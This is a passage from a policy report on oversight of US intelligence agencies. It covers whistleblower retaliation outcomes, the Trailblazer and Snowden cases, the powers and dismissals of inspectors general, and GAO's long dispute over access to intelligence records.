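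Only one of the ICIG's six recent cases succeeded even in part, which is discouraging for complainants, though six cases are too few to support a rate. Four of the six have case numbers from 2023, so they probably took more than two years. In the partly successful case, an employee of the DNI's office said that the office had retaliated for a protected disclosure by not paying for some work and twice denying a promotion. The ICIG referred the case to the office's chief operating officer with one recommendation.

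External panels are even rarer. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the ICIG's office received five requests for a panel, closed three and had 28 under evaluation. At that rate, it would need more than four and a half years to close those 28, even if no new ones arrived. The members of one panel were not yet all in place. After a former employee alleged that an official had improperly refused someone a panel, the office reviewed its process and moved the work to its lawyers in February 2026, which may speed up the handling of requests.

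The FBI figures are better but still low. Adjudicators dismissed 24 of the 50 claims for not meeting the basic requirements. In three of the four clearance cases, the Justice Department's inspector general accepted that the FBI would have acted anyway. The employees had broken several rules, including those against theft and giving classified information to outsiders, so those decisions may well have been right.

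These figures don't measure how many claims had merit. A low success rate could reflect weak claims, timid investigators or the difficulty of proving why a supervisor wrote a bad review. But to someone deciding whether to report a problem, the chance of winning a retaliation claim matters more than the reason for a low rate.

### The Trailblazer complaint

A group of insiders who complained about a secret program in 2002 were largely right, but they suffered for it. The program, Trailblazer, was a National Security Agency project to sort the large volume of digital communications it collected. That September, three recently retired employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, and Diane Roark, who had monitored the agency for the House intelligence committee, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. They said the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer after rejecting ThinThread,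 a cheaper system developed in-house. Thomas Drake, a senior executive still at the agency, did not sign the complaint but gave the auditors evidence.

The audit, finished in December 2004, supported the main charge. It found that the agency was using resources inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit the available digital intelligence, and that the system might be less capable, later and significantly more expensive than necessary. The auditors also recorded that many people they interviewed had asked to remain anonymous for fear of reprisal. The agency abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, by most accounts after spending more than $1 billion. The public saw only a heavily redacted version of the audit, in 2011.

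In July 2007 FBI agents investigating who had told *The New York Times* about the government's warrantless surveillance searched the homes of all four complainants. Prosecutors never charged any of the four. Agents searched Drake's home that November. He had spoken to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter about problems at the agency, but said he had disclosed nothing classified. In 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten counts, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping national defense documents, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. Days before the trial in June 2011, prosecutors agreed to drop all ten counts in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation and community service, but his intelligence career was already over.

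Drake had also gone to the press, so the case does not prove that the government prosecuted him for helping the auditors. But the two activities were hard to separate. His lawyers argued that he had kept some of the documents in the indictment for the inspector general's inquiry. John Crane, a former senior official in that inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had helped expose Drake to the Justice Department.

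The protections of 2012 and 2014 came too late for any of them and would have been of limited use. They restrict what an employer may do to someone's job or clearance, so they do not cover an FBI search. A person who reports through lawful channels becomes an obvious suspect when the same subject appears in a newspaper.

### Snowden's argument and the government's reply

Edward Snowden cited the lack of protection for contractors and Drake's treatment as reasons for going to the press in 2013. He also said that he had raised concerns with more than ten officials and that none had acted on them.

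President Obama replied in August 2013 that he had signed a directive protecting intelligence whistleblowers well before the leaks, and that Snowden had other ways to raise his concerns. The National Security Agency later released an email in which Snowden had asked its lawyers how laws and executive orders rank, and said it had found no complaint from him about surveillance. In 2016 the House intelligence committee also reported finding no evidence that he had taken concerns to any oversight official.

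Obama's answer was weak on job protection, because Snowden's employer could have dismissed him for complaining without violating PPD-19. But the government was right that he could have used the 1998 procedure, and that this gap did not make it lawful to give secrets to journalists. If he did raise his concerns more widely, no record of it has become public.

Since 2018, contractors in Snowden's position have had the protection from retaliation that he lacked. Even with that protection, a complaint through the proper channels about the best-known program he exposed, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, would have gone to people who already knew of it and had let it continue. The intelligence committees had been told about the program, and a secret court had approved it. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the collection went beyond what Congress had authorized.

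## What inspectors general can see, and who can stop or remove them

The complaint procedure and most of the protection from reprisal depend on an inspector general. The engineer's claim about the 200 trials is only her word until somebody obtains the company's logs, which an inspector general has the legal power to do. But inspectors general work inside the executive branch. The head of the agency can sometimes stop an inquiry, and the president can dismiss the inspector general.

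### Records, witnesses and reports

The CIA was the last major federal agency without an inspector general established by law, according to Kaiser's *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General* (1989). Congress created one in late 1989 that had more independence than the agency's old in-house office but less authority than most other inspectors general.

The CIA's in-house office had shown why independence mattered. The agency's *Briefing Book for the DDCI*, an old internal document, records that its inspector general knew of questionable activities, some of which went on for years with top management's approval. It also records the objection of Lawrence Houston, for many years the agency's general counsel, who thought staff would stop being candid with an inspector general who reported to anyone but the director. He may have been right, but candor does little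 good if the inspector general reports to a director who has already approved the activity.

The ICIG can question any employee or contractor of the intelligence agencies and has direct access to the agencies' records. An agency can't refuse access merely because the material is highly classified, according to *Title 50, §3033*, PolicyRisk's annotated copy of the statute. Someone who refuses to cooperate can lose their job. The CIA's inspector general has similar access within the CIA.

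Subpoenas matter mostly for people and companies outside the government. The ICIG could use one to obtain the engineer's logs from her employer, but has to get records from federal agencies by other means. The Pentagon's inspector general can also compel witnesses to testify, according to the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *About the DoW Office of Inspector General*. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

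Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year through the heads of their agencies. The ICIG must certify in these reports whether the office had "full and direct access to all information" it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). A similar rule applies to the CIA's inspector general. Neither office has to publish its reports.

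An inspector general who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must report it to the agency head immediately, and the agency head must send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days. This "seven-day letter" doesn't require a complainant, so an inspector general who found the engineer credible could use it even if her complaint failed the test for an urgent concern.

### The power to prohibit an inquiry

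All three inspectors general have a superior who can stop their work on national security grounds. The ICIG's statute (Legal Information Institute, *50 U.S. Code § 3033*, 2019) lets the DNI prohibit an investigation, inspection, audit or review before it starts, or stop one already under way. The U.S. Code gives the CIA's director the same power and extends it to subpoenas.

| Inspector general | Who can stop an inquiry | When | What Congress must receive |
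|---|---|---|---|
| ICIG | DNI | To protect vital national security interests | The DNI's reasons, within 7 days, to the intelligence committees |
| CIA | CIA director | To protect vital national security interests | The director's reasons, within 7 days, to the intelligence committees |
| Defense Department | Secretary of defense | To preserve national security, if the inquiry needs access to intelligence, sensitive operational plans or similar secrets | A statement from the inspector general within 30 days, then the secretary's reasons within another 30, to committees including Armed Services |

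The inspectors general of the intelligence community and the CIA may send their own comments to the congressional intelligence committees. A Director of National Intelligence who stopped an inquiry would therefore have a week to justify the decision to lawmakers who could also hear from the inspector general.

There seems to be no public record of a DNI, CIA director or defense secretary using this power, but one may have, since the notices can be classified. The best-known use of a similar power was in January 1998, when Attorney General Janet Reno blocked the release of a finished report by the Justice Department's inspector general on allegations linking the CIA, the Nicaraguan Contras and crack cocaine dealers. Reno cited law enforcement concerns, and the report came out that July.

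Officials have easier ways to avoid an inquiry than prohibiting it. If an inspector general doesn't know that a program exists, officials don't need to prohibit an inquiry into it, so they never have to send Congress the seven-day notice. An agency can also delay handing over records. In early 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office, according to Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. The department had revoked or denied access to at least eight databases, and the inspector general believed this was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications. In February the department's general counsel had asked for a list of open audits and investigations, and suggested that the secretary could shut investigations down.

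### The NSA's surveillance program

On October 4, 2001, President Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect certain international communications, and records of many more, without the court orders the law normally required. Congress learned most of what it knows about the program's internal oversight from a review it ordered in 2008, which five inspectors general completed in July 2009.

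The NSA's inspector general, Joel Brenner, was not briefed on the program until August 2002, ten months after it began, according to a draft of his office's part of the review that *The Guardian* published in 2013. The reviewers could not establish exactly why it took so long. The agency's general counsel told them that the president would not allow it sooner. Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, recalled having to make a case to the White House. Brenner pointed out that he had taken the job only in April 2002, so officials may have been reluctant to brief a newcomer or the acting inspector general before him.

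Once Brenner had access, his office began checking whether the agency's staff stayed within the limits of the president's orders, but it could not check whether the orders were lawful. David Addington, the vice president's counsel, refused Brenner's request to see the Justice Department's legal opinion on the program. Brenner found it strange that the agency had to run a program with obvious legal questions without knowing the legal theory behind it.

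Until May 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel with access to the program. The lawyers who took over the work concluded that his analysis misdescribed the program and that part of it lacked adequate legal support. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify the program. Bush renewed it anyway, then changed it after senior officials, including the FBI's director, prepared to resign. The five inspectors general later said that relying on one lawyer for the initial assessment was "extraordinary and inappropriate."

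The lawyers who forced the change had received access to both the program and the legal opinion, while the inspector general had access only to the program. The public learned of the program from *The New York Times* in December 2005. When the Justice Department's ethics office tried to investigate the lawyers' conduct in 2006, Bush refused its staff the clearances they needed, and the inquiry stopped until late 2007.

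### The CIA's detention program

The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, had much better access to the agency's secret prisons. In November 2002 the head of the CIA's operations directorate told Helgerson's office that the agency was detaining and interrogating terrorism suspects abroad. Abu Zubaydah, the program's first important prisoner, had been captured about eight months earlier. In January 2003 the same official reported that interrogators might have used unauthorized methods on another prisoner. Some employees separately told the office they feared the agency was violating human rights.

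Helgerson opened a review that month and finished it on May 7, 2004. His staff conducted more than 100 interviews, visited a prison and watched interrogation videotapes, which the CIA destroyed in 2005. They counted at least 83 uses of waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, on Abu Zubaydah and 183 on Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. They found that interrogators had poured water differently from the way the Justice Department had approved. One interrogator had threatened a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill. Helgerson concluded that the program had produced useful intelligence, but he could not establish how much of it came from the harsh methods, and he found no evidence that the plots the program uncovered were imminent.

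Within weeks, the review led the CIA's director, George Tenet, to suspend the harsh methods while he waited for new legal and policy approval. Jack Goldsmith, who then headed the Office of Legal Counsel, had raised concerns that the methods in use differed from the approved ones. The Justice Department later approved the methods again, with more medical monitoring and tighter conditions, and the CIA used some of them until 2007.

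Few people outside the executive branch had seen the findings, so few could object. The leaders of the two intelligence committees could read the review in the summer of 2004. The CIA did not brief the committees' other members on the program until September 6, 2006, the day Bush acknowledged it publicly. A lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union led to the public release of a substantial version of the review in August 2009, more than five years after Helgerson finished it.

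| | NSA surveillance | CIA detention |
|---|---|---|
| When the inspector general learned of the program | August 2002, 10 months after it began | November 2002, about 8 months after the first important capture |
| What he could examine | Whether staff followed the president's orders, but not the legal opinion | The interrogation records, the videotapes and the legal advice |
| What changed afterward | Newly briefed Justice Department lawyers forced changes in March 2004 | Tenet suspended the harsh methods, which later resumed under tighter rules |

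Helgerson could compare what the lawyers had approved with what the interrogators did, and show that they differed. Brenner never had the document he needed for such a comparison. In both cases, an executive branch official decided when the inspector general would learn of the program, and it was well under way by then.

In 2007 Hayden, who by then ran the CIA, ordered a review of Helgerson's work as inspector general after officers complained that his investigations were unfair and slow. Some lawmakers regarded the review as intimidation. It ended in early 2008, when Helgerson accepted several changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about his office. Hayden had earlier argued for giving another inspector general access, which suggests that an agency head's support for inspectors general can depend on the subject of the inquiry.

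### Dismissals from 2020 to 2026

The president can remove the ICIG or the CIA's inspector general for any reason, but must explain why to the intelligence committees 30 days in advance. On April 3, 2020, nearly seven months after Atkinson notified Congress of the Ukraine complaint, Trump told the committees he was removing Atkinson because he no longer had full confidence in him. The next day Trump told reporters that Atkinson had done a "terrible job" and had taken a "fake report" to Congress. Atkinson said he believed he had lost his job for carrying out his legal duties.

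Trump gave Congress the 30 days' notice but put Atkinson on leave immediately, so Congress had no time to respond while the inspector general was still at work. Under the U.S. Code, a president now can't put the ICIG on leave during the notice period unless the president finds that the ICIG's presence at work poses a specific kind of threat and reports that finding to the committees. The notice of removal must also identify any inquiry into the inspector general that the president relied on.

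On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government without advance notice. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 dismissals, while most news accounts give 17. The dismissals, sent in identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities," took effect immediately. Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, was among those dismissed. The inspectors general of the intelligence community and the CIA, whose offices are governed by separate statutes, were not dismissed.

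Eight of the inspectors general Trump had removed sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that he had broken the law, because he had neither notified Congress nor given a reason. But she declined to reinstate them, since he could lawfully have removed them again after 30 days. A notice requirement does little to deter a president if breaking it has no practical consequence. In October, as Pasternak points out, Trump dismissed the Export-Import Bank's inspector general in much the same way.

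By Public Citizen's count, Trump had dismissed 21 inspectors general by early 2026, in addition to five whom he removed in 2020. Three of the later dismissals closely followed a dispute:

- Paul Martin, of the US Agency for International Development, lost his job the day after warning that staff cuts had weakened controls over $8.2 billion in humanitarian aid.
- René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Education Department, lost hers 12 days after telling Congress that the department was withholding documents.
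- Joe Allen, of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, was preparing to tell Congress that his agency was not cooperating.

None of this proves why Trump dismissed any of them, but the timing would worry an inspector general who was about to send a similar letter.

Some of their replacements had worked for the officials they now oversee. Public Citizen, citing a count by Government Executive, reports that six of the first eight inspectors general Trump appointed in his second term had held political or policy jobs in his administrations. Fox is the example closest to secret programs. The administration has also placed political appointees inside some of the offices, as Gabbard did when she put her adviser in the ICIG's office.

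Long vacancies have a similar effect. The Senate did not confirm Storch's successor, Platte Moring, until December 2025, according to the Department of War Office of Inspector General (2026). Acting inspectors general have the same legal powers as permanent ones, but one who wants the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who would award it. For most departments, the law limits this risk by requiring an acting inspector general to come from an inspector general's office.

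### The president's case

Trump has some good arguments on removing inspectors general. The Constitution makes the president responsible for the executive branch, and Congress has never limited the removal of inspectors general to causes such as misconduct. Congress considered such a limit, but a president who had to prove misconduct might be unable to dismiss someone who was merely bad at the job. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear how *Trump v. Slaughter*, a recent Supreme Court decision on the president's removal power, might affect Congress's options for appointing and removing inspectors general.

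Trump's dismissals have a precedent from 1981, when Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general he inherited, later rehiring some of them. Barack Obama and Joe Biden each removed one. Trump called his own dismissals "a very standard thing to do", which is hard to reconcile with the record of the four decades between Reagan's dismissals and his.

Trump's stated reason was weaker than his legal position. He told reporters that he did not know the inspectors general he had dismissed, but that "some people thought" some were unfair or not doing their jobs. He may have been right about some of them, but the law required him to tell Congress which ones and why, and he could have done so if he had reviewed their work.

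### Hegseth's changes to complaint handling

In a speech to senior officers on September 30, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the inspector general process had been "weaponized" and put "complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat". Some current and former officials told Reuters that people in the military do use complaints to settle scores, since an open case can delay a promotion or even a retirement (*'Assault on oversight'*, 2025).

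In a memo that day, reproduced in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Announced Memorandums* (2025), Hegseth told the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force departments to work with the Pentagon's inspector general on new rules for administrative investigations. Investigators must decide within seven working days whether a complaint is credible, then either close it or open an investigation. They must update the subject of the complaint, the subject's commander and the complainant every 14 days. They must also keep detailed records on people who complain repeatedly.

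Faith Williams of the Project on Government Oversight criticized the memo's tone but told Nextgov that the quick initial credibility check and regular updates might be beneficial (*Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence*, 2025). An official who spoke to Reuters doubted that overworked staff could evaluate a difficult complaint in a week.

Two of the rules would cause particular problems in a secret program. The memo classes a complaint as non-credible if it arrives more than a year after the event, unless there is compelling new evidence. An officer who joins a restricted program and discovers that someone falsified a test 14 months earlier could not have reported it sooner. The updates must list the "forthcoming steps" of the investigation. They may not include internal deliberations, but in a program with 30 people, a note that investigators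 will interview the test team next could give someone enough warning to delete a file.

Some of the memo's critics overlooked its limits. Hegseth ordered most of the changes only as far as the law permits, so they can't override the procedure for urgent concerns. He announced "no more anonymous complaints" in his speech, but the memo on inspectors general does not ban them. A separate memo, the Department of War's *Implementation of Military Equal Opportunity and Equal Employment Opportunity Reform Plan* (2025), replaces anonymous reporting in the military's equal-opportunity program. In a letter that November, House Oversight Democrats (2025) treated the second memo as evidence that he meant to end anonymous whistleblowing in general. Their point that existing rules allow 60 days to review a reprisal complaint was better supported.

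The speech may matter more than the memo, because a sergeant deciding whether to call a hotline is more likely to have heard "no more anonymous complaints" than to have read which office the rule covers. Anonymous and repeated complaints can be valuable. Andrew Bakaj, who represents the complainant in the Gabbard case and once worked in the Pentagon inspector general's office, described a former client who examined contracts and complained several times. One of her last complaints provided evidence of a multimillion-dollar fraud.

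### Money, staff and output

Four days before Hegseth's speech, the White House budget office told the council that represents federal inspectors general that it would get no money for the new fiscal year. A spokesperson called inspectors general "corrupt, partisan" and said that some had lied to the public. The small council trains investigators, investigates misconduct by inspectors general and hosts many of their websites. It had to furlough 25 employees, and the websites of at least 15 inspectors general went offline, including some of their complaint forms.

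Two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, objected that Congress had intended the council to have the money. The budget office released funds in November, after more than a month. A House bill would now abolish the council. CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), signed by a group of nonprofits, urges lawmakers to reject the bill.

Inspectors general have also lost many staff. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) gives averages for Cabinet departments. The Partnership is a nonprofit that wants Congress to protect these offices, but its figures come from federal personnel data and the inspectors general's own reports.

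| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Staff, December 2024 to May 2026 | Down 19 percent |
| Audit reports, October 2025 – March 2026, compared with the 2020–2024 average | Down 15 percent |
| Investigative reports, same comparison | Down 25 percent |

The government was shut down for 43 days of that half-year, which may explain some of the drop in output. The counts also give a review of one building the same weight as an audit of a whole department. However, the three offices that lost the largest share of their staff, at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, each more than 50 percent. The shutdown affected all the offices, so it doesn't easily explain why reports fell most at those three.

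By Public Citizen's count, the staff of the Pentagon's inspector general, who oversees most of the largest intelligence agencies, fell 14 percent, from 1,874 in 2024 to 1,616 in 2026. Neither group gives figures for the inspectors general of the intelligence community or the CIA. Cuts can be especially damaging in secret work because replacements need a clearance and access to each restricted program before they start.

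### Who investigates the inspectors general

The claim that inspectors general answer to nobody has some support. Complaints against them go to the Integrity Committee of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, and most of the committee's members are themselves inspectors general. Between October 2020 and March 2025, the committee received 16,245 complaints, selected 460 cases for review and completed 15 investigations, according to GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026).

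That is one completed investigation for every 1,083 complaints, but this ratio probably makes the committee look worse than it is. The committee can investigate only inspectors general and a few other senior officials, so many of the complaints may have been about something else. The 460 cases are a fairer basis for comparison, and the committee completed about one investigation for every 31 of them.

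GAO's findings about how the committee works are more damaging. One staff member could dismiss a complaint as frivolous, although the committee's own rules required a second opinion from a lawyer. The law limits an investigation to 150 days, but the five that GAO examined took between 427 and 1,246. In some cases the committee's final report reached different conclusions from the investigators', without a detailed explanation.

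Someone with a valid complaint against an inspector general could therefore wait more than three years for an answer. This delay should concern whistleblowers as much as agency heads, because an inspector general who buries complaints can do as much harm as one who pursues weak ones.

The council accepted GAO's recommendations. According to Government Executive's *Who watches the watchdogs?*, council chair Cheryl Mason blamed the delays partly on the committee's design, in which all members have other full-time jobs and rely on other inspectors general to investigate. The House Oversight Committee (2026), which has a Republican majority, demanded immediate fixes.

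An inspector general may go undisciplined even after the committee finds misconduct. The committee sends its findings to whoever appointed the inspector general, which is the president for the most senior ones. In 2024 it found that Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security inspector general, had abused his authority and committed substantial misconduct. Biden did not discipline him, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed other inspectors general but kept Cuffari. The administration then cut off the council's funding, which also disrupted the committee.

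### Whether a replaceable inspector general can be relied on

Inspectors general have often acted against the officials who could replace them. Atkinson told Congress about a complaint against Trump, who had appointed him. Fox had advised Gabbard but still pressed her, although slowly, for the security direction. In December 2025, within three months of the speech attacking inspectors general, the Pentagon's office reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth had broken department policy by using Signal, a commercial messaging app, on his personal phone to send details of planned air strikes in Yemen. It found that this could have endangered American personnel. The office was then led by an acting inspector general, who had no job security.

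The Signal inquiry was unusually public. A journalist had already published the messages, and the top Republican and top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee had both asked for an investigation, so people would have noticed if the inspector general had dropped it. When a problem arises in a secret program, the inspector general may be the only person outside the program who ever knows about it, so a decision not to investigate could go unnoticed.

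Such cases also leave out the inquiries that never started. Nobody can count the letters that inspectors general decided not to send after seeing what happened to Martin and Rocque. That caution might explain part of the fall in investigative reports, but the loss of staff could also explain the fall.

The threat of dismissal is most effective before an inspector general has told anyone outside the agency. Atkinson lost his job, but Congress already had the complaint, so Trump could only punish him for sending the notice. If Trump had removed him in August 2019, during the 14-day review, an acting inspector general would have decided whether the complaint was credible.

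A complainant can reduce that risk a little by telling the intelligence committees, on the day of filing, that a complaint exists. This works only if someone inside has complained. If an inspector general finds a problem through an audit and is dismissed before reporting it, the committees may not know to ask about it, and the successor decides whether to finish the audit.

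## The Government Accountability Office's access to intelligence agencies

A president can dismiss an inspector general over an unwelcome inquiry. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, is harder to remove, because the 15-year term can end early only through impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress. GAO's auditors also have a broad legal right to see agencies' records, but the CIA and other intelligence agencies have often refused them access, and GAO has almost no way to make the agencies comply.

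### How an audit runs and what GAO can demand

Committees request most audits, but a law or a committee report can also require one, according to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*. Under protocols that GAO issued in the early 2000s, the auditors notify the agency, hold opening and closing meetings with it, and then invite its comments. Later they check whether it has carried out their recommendations. Because the agency knows from the start what the auditors are looking at, this process suits a review of spending better than a search for a falsified test report.

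The engineer in the hypothetical case can't count on protection from retaliation if she takes her logs to GAO. The statutes that protect intelligence employees and contractors who make disclosures do not list GAO's auditors among the approved recipients.

GAO's main advantage over an inspector general, apart from working for Congress, is that it can examine several agencies at once, including ones outside the intelligence community. Hinton described a review of equal employment and disciplinary actions in which the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave auditors full access to the personnel folders they needed. The CIA let them read its regulations and take notes, but did not let them see its personnel folders. An inspector general covering only the CIA could not have compared the agencies in this way.

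Two sections of federal law supply most of GAO's authority. Under 31 U.S.C. 717 it can evaluate the results of government programs and activities. Under 31 U.S.C. 716 every agency, including the CIA, must give it the information it requires about the agency's "duties, powers, activities, organization, and financial transactions". If an agency refuses, GAO can sue in federal court, except in three situations:

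- The record relates to activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.
- Another statute specifically exempts the record from disclosure to GAO.
- The president or the White House budget director certifies that the record concerns internal deliberations or law enforcement of a kind that public-records law lets agencies withhold, and that releasing it could substantially impair the government's operations.

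These exceptions restrict only GAO's power to sue. An intelligence agency must still provide the records, but GAO can't ask a judge to enforce that duty.

Some spending is exempt from GAO audits. The CIA's director can account for confidential, extraordinary or emergency expenses by signing a certificate instead of providing the usual supporting documents. Outside the CIA, only the intelligence committees can review these "unvouchered" accounts. The president can exempt other sensitive intelligence transactions from GAO's financial audits.

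### Walker v. Cheney and the 2017 access law

GAO has struggled to enforce its rights even when no intelligence was involved. In 2001 Representatives Henry Waxman and John Dingell asked it to investigate the energy policy group led by Vice President Dick Cheney. GAO asked who had attended the group's meetings and how the group chose them, and requested the agendas and any minutes. Cheney replied that GAO had no authority to investigate the group, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney*. David Walker, then the comptroller general, sued him in February 2002. The Congressional Research Service noted that May that GAO had never before used its power to sue an executive branch body.

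In December 2002 Judge John Bates dismissed the case without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. He held that Walker had not suffered an injury that would allow him to sue. He also noted that neither chamber of Congress, nor any committee, had subpoenaed the records or authorized the suit. GAO did not appeal.

Congress responded 14 years later with the GAO Access and Oversight Act, enacted in January 2017. The act states that the comptroller general may obtain the records GAO needs for its work, including by suing, and requires courts to recognize that authority. This addresses part of Bates's reasoning, but another judge could still doubt whether the Constitution lets GAO bring such a case. The act also left in place the exception for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, so GAO still cannot sue for most of what a spy agency would want to withhold.

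### Whether the intelligence committees have a monopoly

The executive branch also disputes that GAO has any right to intelligence records. Its position comes largely from an opinion by the Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel, *Investigative Authority of the General Accounting Office* (1988), whose title uses GAO's name until 2004. GAO had begun to study what role information about General Manuel Noriega, Panama's ruler, had played in US policy toward the country, and the White House's National Security Council asked whether it had to cooperate.

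GAO concluded that it could not evaluate the making of foreign policy, partly because section 717 covers programs carried out "under existing law", which it took to mean statutes. The president's power to make foreign policy comes from the Constitution. GAO conceded that some cases would be closer, such as foreign aid, where Congress had legislated.

The other reason is much broader. In 1980 Congress passed a law requiring the executive branch to keep the two intelligence committees informed. The office concluded that Congress meant this to be its only means of obtaining confidential intelligence. It quoted President Carter, who called the law a "comprehensive system" of oversight, and senators who praised it for reducing the number of committees involved. According to a Senate report, seven committees had been receiving reports on covert action, and only two would receive them in future.

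GAO has rejected both arguments for decades. In 1989 it was investigating whether agencies had properly answered Congress's requests for documents on the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels. The Justice Department refused on the same two grounds. In its reply, GAO (1989) wrote that section 717 covers almost any government activity carried out under existing law, including answering a letter from Congress. It added that reviewing how agencies had handled the requests did not require it to obtain any confidential intelligence. GAO still had to tell the committees that it could not finish the work.

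The disagreement came up again when John Negroponte was DNI. GAO had recommended improvements in how agencies share information that is sensitive but unclassified. Negroponte's office declined to comment on the recommendations, saying that the review of intelligence activities was "beyond the GAO's purview", according to POGO's *The Director of National Intelligence is "beyond the GAO's purview"*. GAO replied that neither the 1980 law nor its legislative history made the committees the only route. It also denied that the review had anything to do with the conduct of intelligence.

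GAO's reading of the 1980 law is more convincing than the Justice Department's. The law sets out whom the executive branch must keep informed, which does not imply that nobody else in Congress may ask. The Justice Department's evidence shows that Congress wanted fewer committees to receive secrets routinely, but the speeches it quotes do not mention taking away GAO's existing powers. However, the executive branch can act on its own reading indefinitely, because the ban on suing for intelligence records makes it hard for GAO to get the question before a judge.

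### What the CIA has let auditors see

After Congress created the CIA in 1947, GAO audited the part of the agency's spending that was supported by vouchers. In the late 1950s, GAO proposed to also examine whether the CIA's programs were efficient and effective. The CIA's director agreed but restricted what the auditors could see, and in May 1961 the comptroller general concluded that they could not do the job properly under those conditions. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee agreed in July 1962 that GAO should withdraw, and it stopped auditing the CIA altogether.

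By 2001, GAO auditors had settled for asking the CIA for information case by case. The CIA was most helpful when they wanted its views on subjects other than the agency itself. It arranged a meeting within two weeks on the threat from chemical and biological weapons, and gave auditors detailed briefings on the drug trade before they traveled abroad. Sometimes it let them read the intelligence agencies' joint assessments and take notes, but not keep copies.

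The CIA was much less helpful when the questions concerned its own work. When the auditors reviewed joint assessments of missile threats, it refused to discuss even the general process for writing them. Officials at the Defense, State and Energy departments told the auditors that the CIA had asked them not to cooperate either. In another review, the CIA would not give basic information on the number and nature of its classified computer systems, saying that this was a matter for the committees that oversee intelligence.

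Congress is partly responsible for GAO's limited access to the CIA, because the intelligence committees had generally not asked GAO to review the agency. Hinton told lawmakers that access would not improve much without those committees' support. After talks with the CIA on a written agreement failed in the 1990s, GAO decided that demand for such reviews was too low and its resources too limited to keep pressing for access.

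### The 2010 fight

By 2010 the FBI was also citing the 1988 opinion to keep GAO from reviewing its counterterrorism program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Access to Intel Obstructed by 1988 OLC Opinion*. That year the House and Senate versions of the intelligence bill both included a section 335, which would have reaffirmed GAO's right to the information it needed.

On March 15 Peter Orszag, the White House budget director, wrote that President Obama's advisers would recommend a veto if the section stayed in the bill. Leon Panetta, who then ran the CIA, had introduced a bill as a congressman in 1987 to affirm GAO's authority over the agency.

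Gene Dodaro, then the acting comptroller general, answered Orszag's letter three days later. He found "several misstatements of law and fact" in it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO: White House Erred on Intelligence Oversight*. The White House had argued that the bills would fundamentally change GAO's role. Dodaro replied that they only restated powers GAO already had, and that intelligence agencies had failed to cooperate even on work the intelligence committees had requested. He said GAO did not want to displace those committees.

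In a March 23 letter to Obama, members of Congress (2010), including Senator Daniel Akaka and Representative Ike Skelton, said they wanted GAO to review subjects such as security clearances, the sharing of homeland security information, and staff management. Auditors can review these subjects without learning the names of spies.

The Senate passed a version of the bill in August with no GAO provision, because the two sides had not agreed on one. The September compromise added a new section 348, which required the DNI to write a directive on GAO's access after consulting the comptroller general. Feinstein (2010), then chair of the Senate intelligence committee, stressed in her statement to the Senate, *Intelligence Authorization Act*, that this was "to be the DNI's directive". She cited the Pentagon's rules for GAO access to special access programs as a precedent that had worked.

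The compromise did not resolve the legal dispute. The section, now 50 U.S.C. 3308, requires the directive to be consistent with both GAO's statutes and the National Security Act, the laws the two sides read differently. Robert Litt, the DNI's general counsel, wrote to the Senate committee's leaders that the section did not change the underlying law and gave the DNI "wide latitude". He thought the directive should also conform to the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions, which would include the one from 1988. Obama signed the bill on October 7.

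POGO's *Congress compromises with executive branch on oversight of intel community* objected that the DNI would have far too much power to decide what Congress could see. The objection was fair. According to the U.S. Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States* (2021), the DNI can also amend the directive at any time. The comptroller general can comment on a change but cannot block it.

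### Directive 114

James Clapper, then the DNI, issued ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), usually called Directive 114, which took effect on June 30 of that year. It opens with a promise to cooperate with GAO "to the fullest extent possible". It forbids agencies to refuse requests categorically, or to refuse only because the intelligence budget pays for the program in question. If an agency decides to withhold a document from auditors, it must look for another way to meet their need. Agencies must also answer requests within a reasonable time and warn GAO of delays.

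The exceptions are broad, and some depend on the purpose of the audit as well as on the information.

| Information | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| Finished intelligence reports already in circulation, if relevant to the audit, and information on running government-wide programs | Generally provide it |
| Information within the intelligence committees' purview, for an audit of "core" work | Generally withhold it |
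| Information requested for any other purpose | Decide case by case |
| Information on intelligence sources and methods, or on covert action | Withhold it |

"Core" work includes intelligence collection, analysis, analytical techniques, counterintelligence operations and intelligence funding. That covers most of what an intelligence agency does. Agencies must also consider "executive branch confidentiality interests", which the directive does not define.

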